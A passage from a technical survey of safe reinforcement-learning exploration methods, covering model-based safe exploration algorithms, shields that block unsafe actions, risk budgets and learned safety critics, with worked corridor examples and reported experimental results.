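where B bounds the difference between the true dynamics and the prior model, and exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that one coordinate of a sample lies within ζ of the prior model everywhere. Even if that probability is a generous 5 per cent (φ = 3), with B = 2 and δ = 0.05, two state dimensions require about 66,000 samples and four require about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues used 30.

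SBSRL also needs a policy that stays below the limit by a known margin under every initially plausible model. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it then keeps the expected cost of every episode within τ. It stops after finitely many episodes with a policy within ε of the best in a connected set. That set contains the policies that can be reached from one known to be safe at the start, along a continuous path of policies that all stay some way below the limit. This removes ActSafe's fixed number of expansions, but SBSRL may still miss a separate group of safe policies.

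SBSRL has no reward-free stage. Its agent maximises the task reward, but each policy must also encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward meets this minimum, the agent runs it. Learning ends when no safe policy can meet it.

This stopping rule suits reward-free exploration because it depends on the uncertainty of all safe policies, not their reward. Without a reward, the agent could run any safe policy whose uncertainty meets the minimum. When no such policy is left, the model is accurate for every policy that passes the safety test, and a planner can use it for any later bounded reward. The bound on the number of episodes should still hold, because each episode must provide enough information whatever the reward.

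In Pendulum and CartPole, with five random seeds each, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit in both tasks. These main experiments drew a new random prediction at every step instead of keeping each sampled function fixed, and Vignola and colleagues note that their theory does not cover this shortcut. A separate comparison used fixed functions from the prior, which the theory does cover, and also had no violations.

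*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* avoids the search for a worst model in a different way. Its algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try a new policy but switches to a known cautious one, the prior policy, before the agent risks exceeding the cost limit τ. Before each action, the agent adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes this action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum reaches τ, the prior policy takes over. Suppose τ is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 15. It may take an action with an estimated future cost of 8, but not one with an estimated future cost of 11.

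SOOPER computes the estimate with the model's average prediction and adds an uncertainty penalty at each step. The proof gives a penalty large enough to cover the worst plausible model. With probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected discounted total cost within a set limit in every episode. The assumptions include Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants and a prior policy that is safe under all initially plausible models. From every state, the prior policy's expected future cost must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is stronger than SWEET's requirement that its baseline be safe from the start of an episode.

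SOOPER's agent explores by maximising the task reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the theory bounds the total reward it forgoes while learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* argues against a separate reward-free stage because the agent spends effort learning a policy unrelated to its task and may perform arbitrarily badly in the meantime. Both objections assume that there is a task, so they do not apply when none exists yet.

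The fallback rule does not use the reward, and its guarantee holds whichever new policy the agent proposes. An agent could therefore propose policies that seek only uncertainty and still be safe. However, if every reward is zero, the bound on forgone reward does not guarantee any coverage.

In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy. Each cost figure was an average over 128 episodes. Adding random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions between −1 and 1 did not push it over the limit. In five training runs on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, it met the limit throughout and earned about twice the prior policy's reward. SBSRL, after first learning from recorded drives, also kept a similar car within its limit in three runs.

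Both papers used neural-network ensembles on the car. Vignola and colleagues state that their Gaussian-process theorems do not apply to this version. SOOPER's safety theorem assumes calibration, so it applies only if the ensemble is calibrated in practice. SOOPER's prior policy also already encoded some knowledge of the task. In a navigation test, an agent that used this policy only as a fallback and learned its own from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes. A reward-free agent would not normally have a prior policy with such knowledge.

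### Expanding the zone and the model together

The methods above limit average cost. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* presents safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), which instead requires every state the agent enters to be safe. SEE assumes deterministic dynamics. For each state and action, the agent starts with a set of possible next states that must include the true one.

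A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the agent never has to leave safety. All its states must be safe, and every possible next state must again have an action in the zone. SEE finds the largest such zone by solving

G(s,a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s))·γ·max_{s′} min_{a′} G(s′,a′),

where c(s) is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and s′ ranges over the possible next states. If the worst case leads to an unsafe state after N steps, G equals γᴺ. It is zero only if the agent can avoid unsafe states forever, so the zone consists of the pairs with G = 0.

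The agent then tries every pair in the zone and records the result, which it can do because SEE assumes that it can start in any state it chooses. The dynamics are deterministic, so one trial shows what an action does in a given state. The results also restrict what can happen outside the zone, because the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that similar states and actions must lead to similar next states. SEE deletes next states that violate this restriction from its model, which may enlarge the zone, and repeats the process. It reaches an equilibrium when neither the zone nor the model changes.

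SEE uses no reward. At the end, the agent knows the exact result of every action in the zone, so a planner could find the best policy within the zone for any later reward. But the equilibrium zone can be smaller than the one an agent with perfect knowledge would find. Deleting every impossible next state is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm deletes only those that fail a simpler test, which may leave the zone smaller still.

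The experiments covered three small control tasks on grids and produced no violations. The table shows how much SEE found of the largest truly feasible zone.

| Task | Assumed Lipschitz constant | Rounds | Share of the zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (position and speed) | 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52.05% |
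| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3.00 | 10 | 95.78% |

The true constant of the double integrator is about 1.73. Overestimating it by 16 per cent reduced coverage from all of the zone to almost none. The grid probably explains why the change is so abrupt. If the agent knows that one action leads to (0,0), the next state for a pair at distance 1 can be no farther from (0,0) than the assumed constant. Nine grid points meet this condition when the constant is 1.73 or 1.90, but 13 do when it is 2.00. Underestimating the constant could make SEE delete the true next state and certify an unsafe action.

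Coverage also depended on where the initial model was exact. For the double integrator and the pendulum, this was a small region around the resting state. When the double integrator's region contained only the resting state, SEE found 0.04 per cent of the zone. The unicycle needed no such region, because states beyond the obstacle and heading away from it were easy to recognise as safe.

SEE has to go through every combination of state and action, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of combinations. The double integrator already has 6,355. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* suggests neural networks for larger problems but does not test them.

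### Cheaper estimates when the transitions are known

Computing time also limits Gaussian processes, because the time per update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) addresses this for the simpler problem that SafeMDP solves, where the agent knows all transitions but not which states are safe. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates each state's safety value as a weighted average of measurements within a distance λ of that state. A new measurement affects only nearby states, so the time per update does not grow with the amount of data.

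The agent needs a safe seed and the Lipschitz constant L of the safety function. Its error bound is Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks with data. As in SafeMDP, the agent certifies states that it can reach and return from, and with probability at least 1 − δ it never enters an unsafe state. Like SNO-MDP, it expands the safe set before it seeks reward. This first phase uses no reward and ends once the uncertainty in the certified set is small enough.

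The term Lλ reduces coverage because it never disappears, even with unlimited data. In the experiments, L was 0.08 and λ was 1, so the estimated safety value must exceed the limit by at least 0.16 to certify a neighbouring cell. Half of this is the usual Lipschitz margin and half is the permanent error allowance, Lλ.

The allowance also weakens the reward guarantee. The permitted shortfall is more than 16 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, where an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step scores 100. This shortfall comes from estimating the reward from measurements, so it would not arise if the agent received the exact reward function after exploring.

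Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP on Martian terrain. CoLSafe-MDP took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore and had no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The paper also reports that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states as safe, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP. The 1,979 figure is impossible for the terrain the paper describes, a 40 by 40 grid with only 1,600 states, about a sixth of them unsafe. SNO-MDP also ran with its early-stopping test, so its smaller certified set doesn't show that it explored less well.

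## Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield checks an agent's actions and blocks those that could break a safety rule. A designer usually computes the shield before the agent starts exploring, using the rule and a model of the dynamics that matter for safety, whereas SRF-UCRL and ActSafe learn what is safe while they explore. If the model is right, the shield protects the agent from the first step onward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. The agents in that paper have a reward, but the shield does not use it.

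### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, using operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Some rules only name forbidden states, such as "never enter the pit", while others concern sequences of events. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

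Computing the shield takes four steps.

1. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whatever the rule depends on. For the tank, it tracks how long ago the valve changed.
2. The designer supplies an abstraction, a simplified model that lists what could happen after each action, without probabilities. It must include everything the real environment can do, and it may include more.
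3. The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. In each round, the environment produces any observation l that the abstraction allows, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent loses if it breaks the rule.
4. The program finds the winning region W, which contains the game states from which the agent can keep the rule forever. It starts with all states in which the rule holds. It then removes every state where some observation would leave the agent without an action that leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.

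In game state g, after observation l, the allowed actions are

{a : next(g,l,a) ∈ W}.

The tank's shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, which would fill a tank holding 94. Below 4 litres, the shield blocks closing the valve, because 3 litres could drain before the valve may open again. The game has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

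In the corridor, the shield forbids moving right from cell 3, however unlikely a fall is. SRF-UCRL similarly works backwards from unsafe states, but it uses observed transitions and only covers steps up to the end of the episode.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the abstraction is correct, the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one allowed action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, taking that action would leave the agent with a nonzero chance of breaking the rule, whatever it did afterwards.

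### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The agent may also submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. A post-posed shield works even with a fixed policy, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

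When a shield corrects an action, the designer must decide what the agent should learn about the action it proposed but never took. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest giving that action either a penalty or the reward of its replacement. In both cases the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after learning.

An agent that explores without a task reward can get stuck trying an action that the shield blocks. Suppose the corridor agent earns a bonus of 1/√n for each action, where n counts how often it has taken that action, and a post-posed shield turns every attempted crossing into a move left. The crossing's count stays at zero, so its bonus never shrinks, while the bonuses for all other actions do. The agent therefore keeps returning to cell 3 to attempt the crossing. A preemptive shield avoids this if the agent also leaves blocked actions out of its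 planning, as SRF-UCRL does.

A post-posed shield can also corrupt the data if the agent records the action it proposed instead of the one it took. The planner would then infer that moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 2.

With a preemptive shield, the environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. Alshiekh and colleagues use this to show that learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees. By the same reasoning, RF-UCRL can explore with a shield and cover everything the agent can still reach. If the rule depends on past events, the MDP's states must also include the state of the automaton that tracks those events. Doubling the number of states quadruples the leading term of RF-UCRL's bound.

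### One shield for every later task

Computing the shield doesn't require a reward, so the designer can finish it before anyone has chosen a task. As with SRF-UCRL, the lack of data on blocked actions does no harm if the later policy must obey the same absolute rule and use the same shield.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that determines which actions to allow before the agent starts exploring. In one task, a robot must cross a grid while a janitor moves about at random, and it can learn how much fuel each surface takes only by driving on it. Before the robot moves, the method computes a permissive strategy, which allows several actions in some states and keeps the collision probability within a limit whichever of them the robot picks. The robot then explores within this strategy to learn each surface's fuel use.

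Junges and colleagues assume that the robot knows all transition probabilities. An agent that knew them could plan for any reward function without exploring, so a shield is useful for reward-free exploration mainly when the safety model can be simpler than the environment, as it often can. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield in the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers, while the agent still had to learn how the rest of the game behaves. The agent never broke the rule and scored about as well as it did without the shield.

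### When the model is wrong

If the abstraction leaves out something that can happen, the shield may permit a harmful action. A designer who believes the floor beyond cell 3 is solid will build a shield that allows the crossing.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield also stops blocking actions once an observation contradicts the abstraction. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction, so a contradiction counts as a win for the agent in the game. Every later action then leads to a winning state, so the shield allows it. A designer could instead have the agent stop, or switch to a known safe policy, at the first contradiction.

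If the abstraction includes events that cannot happen, the agent loses coverage. Suppose the abstraction does not distinguish between cells 1, 2 and 3. Any move right might then end in the pit according to the abstraction, so the shield keeps the agent in cell 1. A fall would reveal a missing transition, but the agent cannot discover an extra one because the shield stops it from trying the action.

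### Small risks add up

Absolute rules are too strict for environments where every useful action carries some risk, so a probabilistic shield permits small risks. For each action, the simplest kind calculates the lowest probability of harm the agent can still achieve after taking it, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

In the corridor, each crossing has a 10 per cent chance of a fall. A shield with a limit of 5 per cent blocks the crossing, so the agent never sees cells 4 to 6. A shield with a limit of 10 per cent allows it every time, and over 20 crossings the chance of at least one fall is 88 per cent. When the agent proposes single actions, no limit makes the shield allow only some of the crossings, whereas SWEET can cross in half of its episodes with a limit of 0.05.

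In 2020, Jansen and colleagues proposed an influential version, the δ-shield, which compares each action with the safest one available. With δ = 0.5, it permits an action that carries up to twice the minimum risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains why this does not guarantee a limit on the total risk. In one of its examples, the safest route involves a single risk of 10 per cent, but the agent can also take three such risks in a row. The shield can permit each of them, although together they raise the probability of harm to 27.1 per cent. The δ-shield can also be too strict. In the corridor, the safest action has no risk, so the maximum permitted risk is also zero and the shield blocks the crossing.

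How far ahead a shield looks also matters. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a shield that normally permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next h steps with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The shield ignores risks the agent has already taken. In their crossroads task, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but may end in an unsafe state. In the gravity task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table shows averages over 100 training runs.

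| Steps of lookahead h | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

At the crossroads, even 75 steps of lookahead did not keep the agent off the risky road.

Looking many steps ahead normally requires a detailed model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid the need for one by shielding options, which are courses of action that last several steps. A learned critic estimates the probability that the agent will complete an option safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and task performance was the same.

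### A risk budget for each episode

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total risk of an episode by giving the agent a budget. The agent starts with a budget q equal to the limit τ, here the highest permitted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. At each step it chooses the probability v(a) of each action and assigns a new budget α(s′) to every possible next state. The shield permits this choice if

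Σ_a v(a)·Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)·α(s′) ≤ q

and if no α(s′) is below β(s′), an upper bound on the lowest probability of harm the agent can achieve from s′. An unsafe state needs a budget of 1.

In the corridor with τ = 0.05, the agent can reach cell 3 with its budget unspent and then attempt the crossing with probability 0.5. It assigns a budget of 1 to the pit and 0 to cells 2 and 4, which uses the whole budget, since 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If it moves left instead, its remaining budget is 0, so it may not cross later in the episode. The agent therefore explores the whole corridor and crosses as often as SWEET's limit allows.

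Without a budget, a shield that allowed a 50 per cent chance of crossing on every visit to cell 3 would exceed the limit. In an episode of ten steps, the agent could return to cell 3 and try again at steps 5, 7 and 9, which would raise its risk of a fall to 9.4 per cent.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that depends only on the current state and budget stays within the limit during and after training. As β approaches the true minimum, the best policy the shield allows approaches the best safe policy. The designer must know the dynamics relevant to safety, including their probabilities.

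In six simulated tasks with safety limits from 0.001 to 0.05, the shielded agent was safe throughout training. It earned the highest or nearly the highest possible reward in all four grid-world tasks that offered a single reward. Two standard methods without a shield, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, seemed to learn the constraint, but neither found a good policy in every task. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. Its safety model included the ghost but not the coins, so the same shield would work for any arrangement of coins.

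*ProSh* (2025) extends risk budgets to agents that have no model of their environment. Its guarantee depends on how accurate a learned risk estimate is, and the theory covers only deterministic environments.

The budget of 0.05 applies to each episode, so the risk still accumulates over the exploration phase. If it applied to the whole phase instead, at most about 5 per cent of runs could include the 860 attempts needed to measure the crossing, because that many attempts almost certainly include a fall.

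### Can a shield block only what breaks the rule?

For absolute rules, the most permissive shield removes only actions that break the rule, if the model is accurate. A classical shield, which tolerates no risk, then prevents every violation and never interferes with a policy that already obeys the rule. This is one reply to the objection that shields ruin exploration by withholding the data the agent was sent to collect.

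Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit on the probability of harm strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with a safe policy. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with one action that is certain to cause harm and another that is harmless. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one room meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always causes harm. When the agent proposes the harmful action in one room, nothing in the episode reveals what it would have done in the other. A shield that permits the action in both rooms therefore allows the limit to be broken, while one that blocks it in either room interferes with the safe policy that takes it only there.

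Junges and colleagues had run into the same difficulty in 2015. In their example, the agent makes two decisions, each with a riskier option. Taking either risk alone is acceptable, but taking both leads to harm with probability 0.36, above the limit of 0.3. A permissive strategy must therefore rule out one of the two riskier options. The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states, so Junges and colleagues do not try to represent all safe policies at once.

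They use a solver to find one permissive strategy at a time. For each state and action, the solver decides whether to permit the action, and it assigns each state a number p(s) such that

p(s) ≥ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a)·p(s′)

for every permitted action a. Every state must have at least one permitted action, p is 1 in harmful states, and p at the start may not exceed the limit. The number p(s) then bounds the probability of harm under the riskiest permitted choices.

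The robot explores within this strategy, and the solver looks for another that permits something new. In the janitor task, the first strategy already contained the best safe policy. In a second task, where a robot had to communicate regularly while it crossed a grid, the lowest cost found was 113.3 with the first strategy and 57.3 after the third. The best possible was 54.5. An agent without a cost to minimise could not stop when it had found a good policy. To prepare for any task, it would have to try every action that some safe strategy permits.

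A strategy that permits many actions can still give poor coverage. Junges and colleagues found that highly permissive strategies often let the agent reach only a small part of the environment, because the solver can permit anything in places the agent never gets to. The corridor has 12 actions, two in each of its six cells. Blocking the crossing still permits 11 of them (92 per cent) but puts half the cells out of reach.

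Heck and colleagues propose shields that gradually permit more actions. Their online shield at first permits only the safest actions. After each episode, it permits each new choice the agent proposed if the riskiest combination of permitted choices would still keep the probability of harm within the limit. The table compares it with a classical shield and with a variant of the δ-shield that permits a fixed amount of extra risk, all at a limit of 5 per cent. Each cell gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

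| Task and agent | Harm without a shield | Classical shield | Fixed extra risk | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, random agent | 73% | 0%, 12% | 0%, 12% | 4.9%, 13% |
| Power management, reward-seeking agent | 48% | 0%, 77% | 48%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% |
| Drone delivery, reward-seeking agent | 24% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% |
| Larger drone delivery, random agent | about 100% | 0%, 76% | 10%, 76% | 4.2%, 76% |

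Only the classical and online shields guarantee that the agent stays within the risk limit. The online shield allowed at least as many choices as the classical one in these four cases, though the gain was small. The online shield requires full knowledge of the transition probabilities, and its final form depends on the order in which the agent proposes choices, since early ones can use up the permitted risk. An agent exploring for coverage should therefore first propose the choices that open up new regions.

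### Collecting data behind a cautious shield

Brorholt and colleagues study an agent that knows which states each action can lead to, but not their probabilities. The agent estimates a range for each probability, and the shield changes as the ranges narrow. A robust shield uses the worst value in each range, and an optimistic one uses the best.

A robust shield can prevent the agent from learning that an action is safe, because it blocks actions of unknown risk as well as those known to be dangerous. In the corridor, the true risk of the crossing is within the 15 per cent limit. But the agent would need about 140 attempts before the upper end of its risk estimate fell to 15 per cent, and the shield blocks every attempt.

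Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and choose any action at random. The corridor agent then tries to cross on one in 40 of its visits to cell 3, so it needs about 5,600 visits to make 140 attempts, about 14 of which end in a fall.

With a limit of 5 per cent, an optimistic shield makes the opposite mistake and permits a crossing it should block. It allows about 140 attempts before the lower end of the estimate rises above the limit.

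A shield can narrow exploration. In one experiment, an agent had to walk around a predator to reach a goal. Over 10,000 episodes, the unshielded agent and one whose shield used the true probabilities both explored widely around their routes. Agents with robust shields, which use ranges of probabilities, reached the goal along a few narrow paths. A shield that used single estimates instead of ranges kept its agent near the start almost all the time.

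Caution did not always make the final policy safer either. In an aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and gathered most of its data there. The robust shield then rated this route as safer than less familiar ones and kept the agent on it, even though a safer route might have existed.

### Guardian: free proposals, restricted actions

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, separate exploration from safety by dividing the agent into two parts. A learner proposes actions without any safety constraint, and a guardian replaces each unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action:

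a_taken = argmin_{a′ safe in s} ‖a′ − a_proposed‖².

The designer supplies a test that classifies every action in every state as safe or unsafe. The guardian does not compute this test from a rule, so the test must already include any lookahead. The system is a post-posed shield for an agent that has a task reward and also learns from recorded data.

Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one affects what the agent learns about. If a vehicle may steer by at most 20 degrees, the guardian changes every larger proposed angle to exactly 20 degrees. The data will contain many turns at the limit and none beyond it.

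Cai and colleagues tested the system on Atari video games. It visited more states, and spread its visits more evenly, than agents with three other safety mechanisms, and nearly matched an agent with no safety mechanism. In a replay of critical situations from Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. If the guardian made every action safe, there would be no violations, so either the designer's test misses some violations or the replay ran without the guardian.

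The guardian also makes the learner count only the safe actions available in a state when estimating that state's value. Cai and colleagues compared this with a version that corrected the agent's actions but let it count unsafe ones in its estimates. That agent took about as long to commit its first violation, but its scores collapsed midway through training. It never took the unsafe actions, so no experience corrected its inflated estimates of their value. The corridor agent that keeps proposing the crossing has the same problem, with an exploration bonus in place of the reward.

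The designer's test does not refer to the task, so the guardian would work equally well with a learner that seeks only uncertainty. The coverage results might not carry over to such a learner, because the Atari agents had a reward and recorded games to guide them.

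## Critics that learn which actions are dangerous

A safety critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely the agent is to fail later if it takes a given action now. The agent trains it on a yes-or-no signal that marks failures, such as a fall or a dropped object. This approach doesn't need a designer who can classify every action as safe or unsafe, as GUARDIAN does, or a model of the dynamics, as a computed shield does. Designers can usually recognise a failure more easily than they can list the actions that lead to one, but the critic can't learn without examples of failure.

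### Estimating the risk of an action

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the critic by a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of one action through the value of the next:

Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s))·γ·E[Q(s′,a′)].

Here I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is a discount factor. A failure ends the episode. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that the agent ever fails. With a smaller γ, a failure N steps away counts as γᴺ instead of 1.

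In the corridor with γ = 0.7, moving right from cell 3 has a value of 0.07, although the true risk is 0.1. For an agent that always goes on to cross, moving right from cell 2 has a value of 0.049.

Discounting can hide distant dangers. Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1 by default. With these settings, an action that makes failure certain in seven steps has a value of 0.08, so it passes. The value exceeds the threshold one step later, but by then the agent may have no safe action left. A higher γ gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that too high a γ spreads the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

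The agent trains the critic without using the reward. It records each transition and whether the state was a failure, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and the right-hand side of the equation, which it computes with a slowly updated copy of the network. After a fall in the corridor, the estimated risk rises first for the pit, then for the crossing, and then for moving right from cell 2.

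A threshold τ, which here applies to an action's estimated risk, turns the critic into a filter:

π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q(s,a) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The agent chooses among the remaining actions with the same relative probabilities as before. Like a shield that checks single actions, this filter allows either every crossing or none. With γ = 0.7, setting τ = 0.05 blocks them all and τ = 0.08 allows them all.

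### Making the mistakes somewhere harmless

Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL, trains the critic where failures do little damage, for example in a simulator or with a robot that moves slowly. The agent then learns a new task, using the critic to filter out risky actions. If the critic rejects every action the agent samples, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. A learned penalty, like the one in the Lagrangian method, also steers the policy towards actions the critic accepts.

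How dangerous an action is depends on what the agent does afterwards. Early in training the agent acts almost at random, so data from then can make even a cautious action look dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on recent episodes in which the critic was already filtering the agent's actions. During pretraining, the agent prefers actions just below the threshold, because their results are the most informative about where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions lies.

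New critics still rejected most safe actions. To counter this, the implementation computed the training targets with actions from the unfiltered policy, which departs from the theory.

The paper proves that every policy the agent tries in the new task has a discounted failure probability of at most τ. The proof makes four assumptions, which the experiments do not rely on:

- The critic is exact for every state and action the agent has experienced.
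- An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above τ.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.
- The pretraining data cover all the states and actions that the agent meets in the new task.

The experiments compared SQRL with standard reinforcement learning and several earlier safe methods in three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent with noisy movements could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route around them. All the methods learned the task, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1 per cent. In a separate test, the agent took the bridge when the threshold was 0.2 and the longer route when it was 0.05.

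In the second task, a four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell in about 5 per cent of cases with SQRL and about three times as often with standard reinforcement learning. In the third, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but standard reinforcement learning performed the task better.

These figures exclude failures during pretraining, which lasted between 50,000 and 1 million steps. They therefore show that a critic's estimates can transfer to a similar task, but not that the whole process is safe.

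### Handing control to a recovery policy

Recovery RL gives the agent two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward, and the recovery policy only to lower the critic's estimated risk. If the task policy proposes an action with an estimated risk above τ, the recovery policy acts instead. In the corridor, the recovery policy would move the agent left from cell 3. Recovery RL switches policies before an unsafe step, whereas SaGui's guide takes over only after one.

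Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the agent starts its task, then keep training both on the agent's own experience. People can collect the recorded violations with simple controllers, for example by steering a simulated robot into the nearest wall.

The agent records each step twice. The record for the task policy contains the action that policy proposed, so that it learns what happens when it proposes an unsafe action. The record for the critic contains the action the agent took. Without the records of proposed actions, the agent rarely completed its task.

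An agent without a reward would need a record of both the actions it proposed and the actions it took. As with a post-posed shield, the planner must use the actions the agent took. The novelty bonus could count proposed actions instead, so the bonus for a blocked crossing would shrink with every attempt and the agent would eventually stop returning to cell 3 to propose it.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each, and on one task with a real surgical robot, with three seeds. In simulation, they compared it with an unconstrained agent and five safe methods, including SQRL. Recovery RL's ratio of completed tasks to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times on the real robot.

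The next table shows the recorded data for five of the tasks and how many later violations happened while the recovery policy was in control. Where there are two percentages, the first is for a recovery policy without a dynamics model and the second is for one with a learned model.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation | Later violations during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83%, 86% |
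| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72%, 58% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 20,000 | 363 | 95%, 98% |
| The same with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 55%, 27% |
| Real robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

In the mazes and the first lifting task, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation or took over too late. On the real robot, the critic did not trigger a recovery before any of the violations.

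In the first lifting task, Recovery RL did much worse without pretraining on the recorded violations, but only slightly worse if the critic and the recovery policy stopped learning after pretraining. About 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

A network trained on few failures may underestimate the risk of actions it has hardly seen. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train a critic, CSC, to overestimate. It minimises

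α·( E_data[Q(s,a)] − E_π[Q(s,a)] ) + ½·E_data[ (Q(s,a) − target)² ].

The squared term is the usual critic loss. In the first term, both averages use recorded states, but one uses the recorded actions and the other uses actions from the current policy. Minimising the difference lowers the estimated risk of the recorded actions and raises that of the current policy's actions.

For a critic stored as a table, the minimum of this loss is easy to calculate. If β(a|s) is the share of the recorded visits to state s in which the agent took action a, then

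Q(s,a) = target + α·(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1).

Suppose the agent moved right on 10 per cent of its recorded visits to cell 3, and its current policy would do so on 30 per cent. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the estimated risk of crossing rises by 1, the highest value the critic allows. If the policy still crossed on 10 per cent of visits, the estimate would not rise, however few crossings the agent had recorded. The increase therefore depends on how far the policy has moved away from the data, not directly on the amount of data.

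The agent accepts an action if

Q(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ)·(τ − F̂),

where τ now limits the failure probability of a whole episode and F̂ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. Otherwise it draws another action from its policy. In practice, it draws up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that action does not pass.

This rule is much stricter than an episode limit of τ. With γ = 0.99, τ = 0.05 and no recent failures, the threshold for an action is 0.0005. An exact critic would therefore block every crossing in the corridor, although an episode limit of 0.05 would allow the agent to cross half of the time.

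### What the bound on failures depends on

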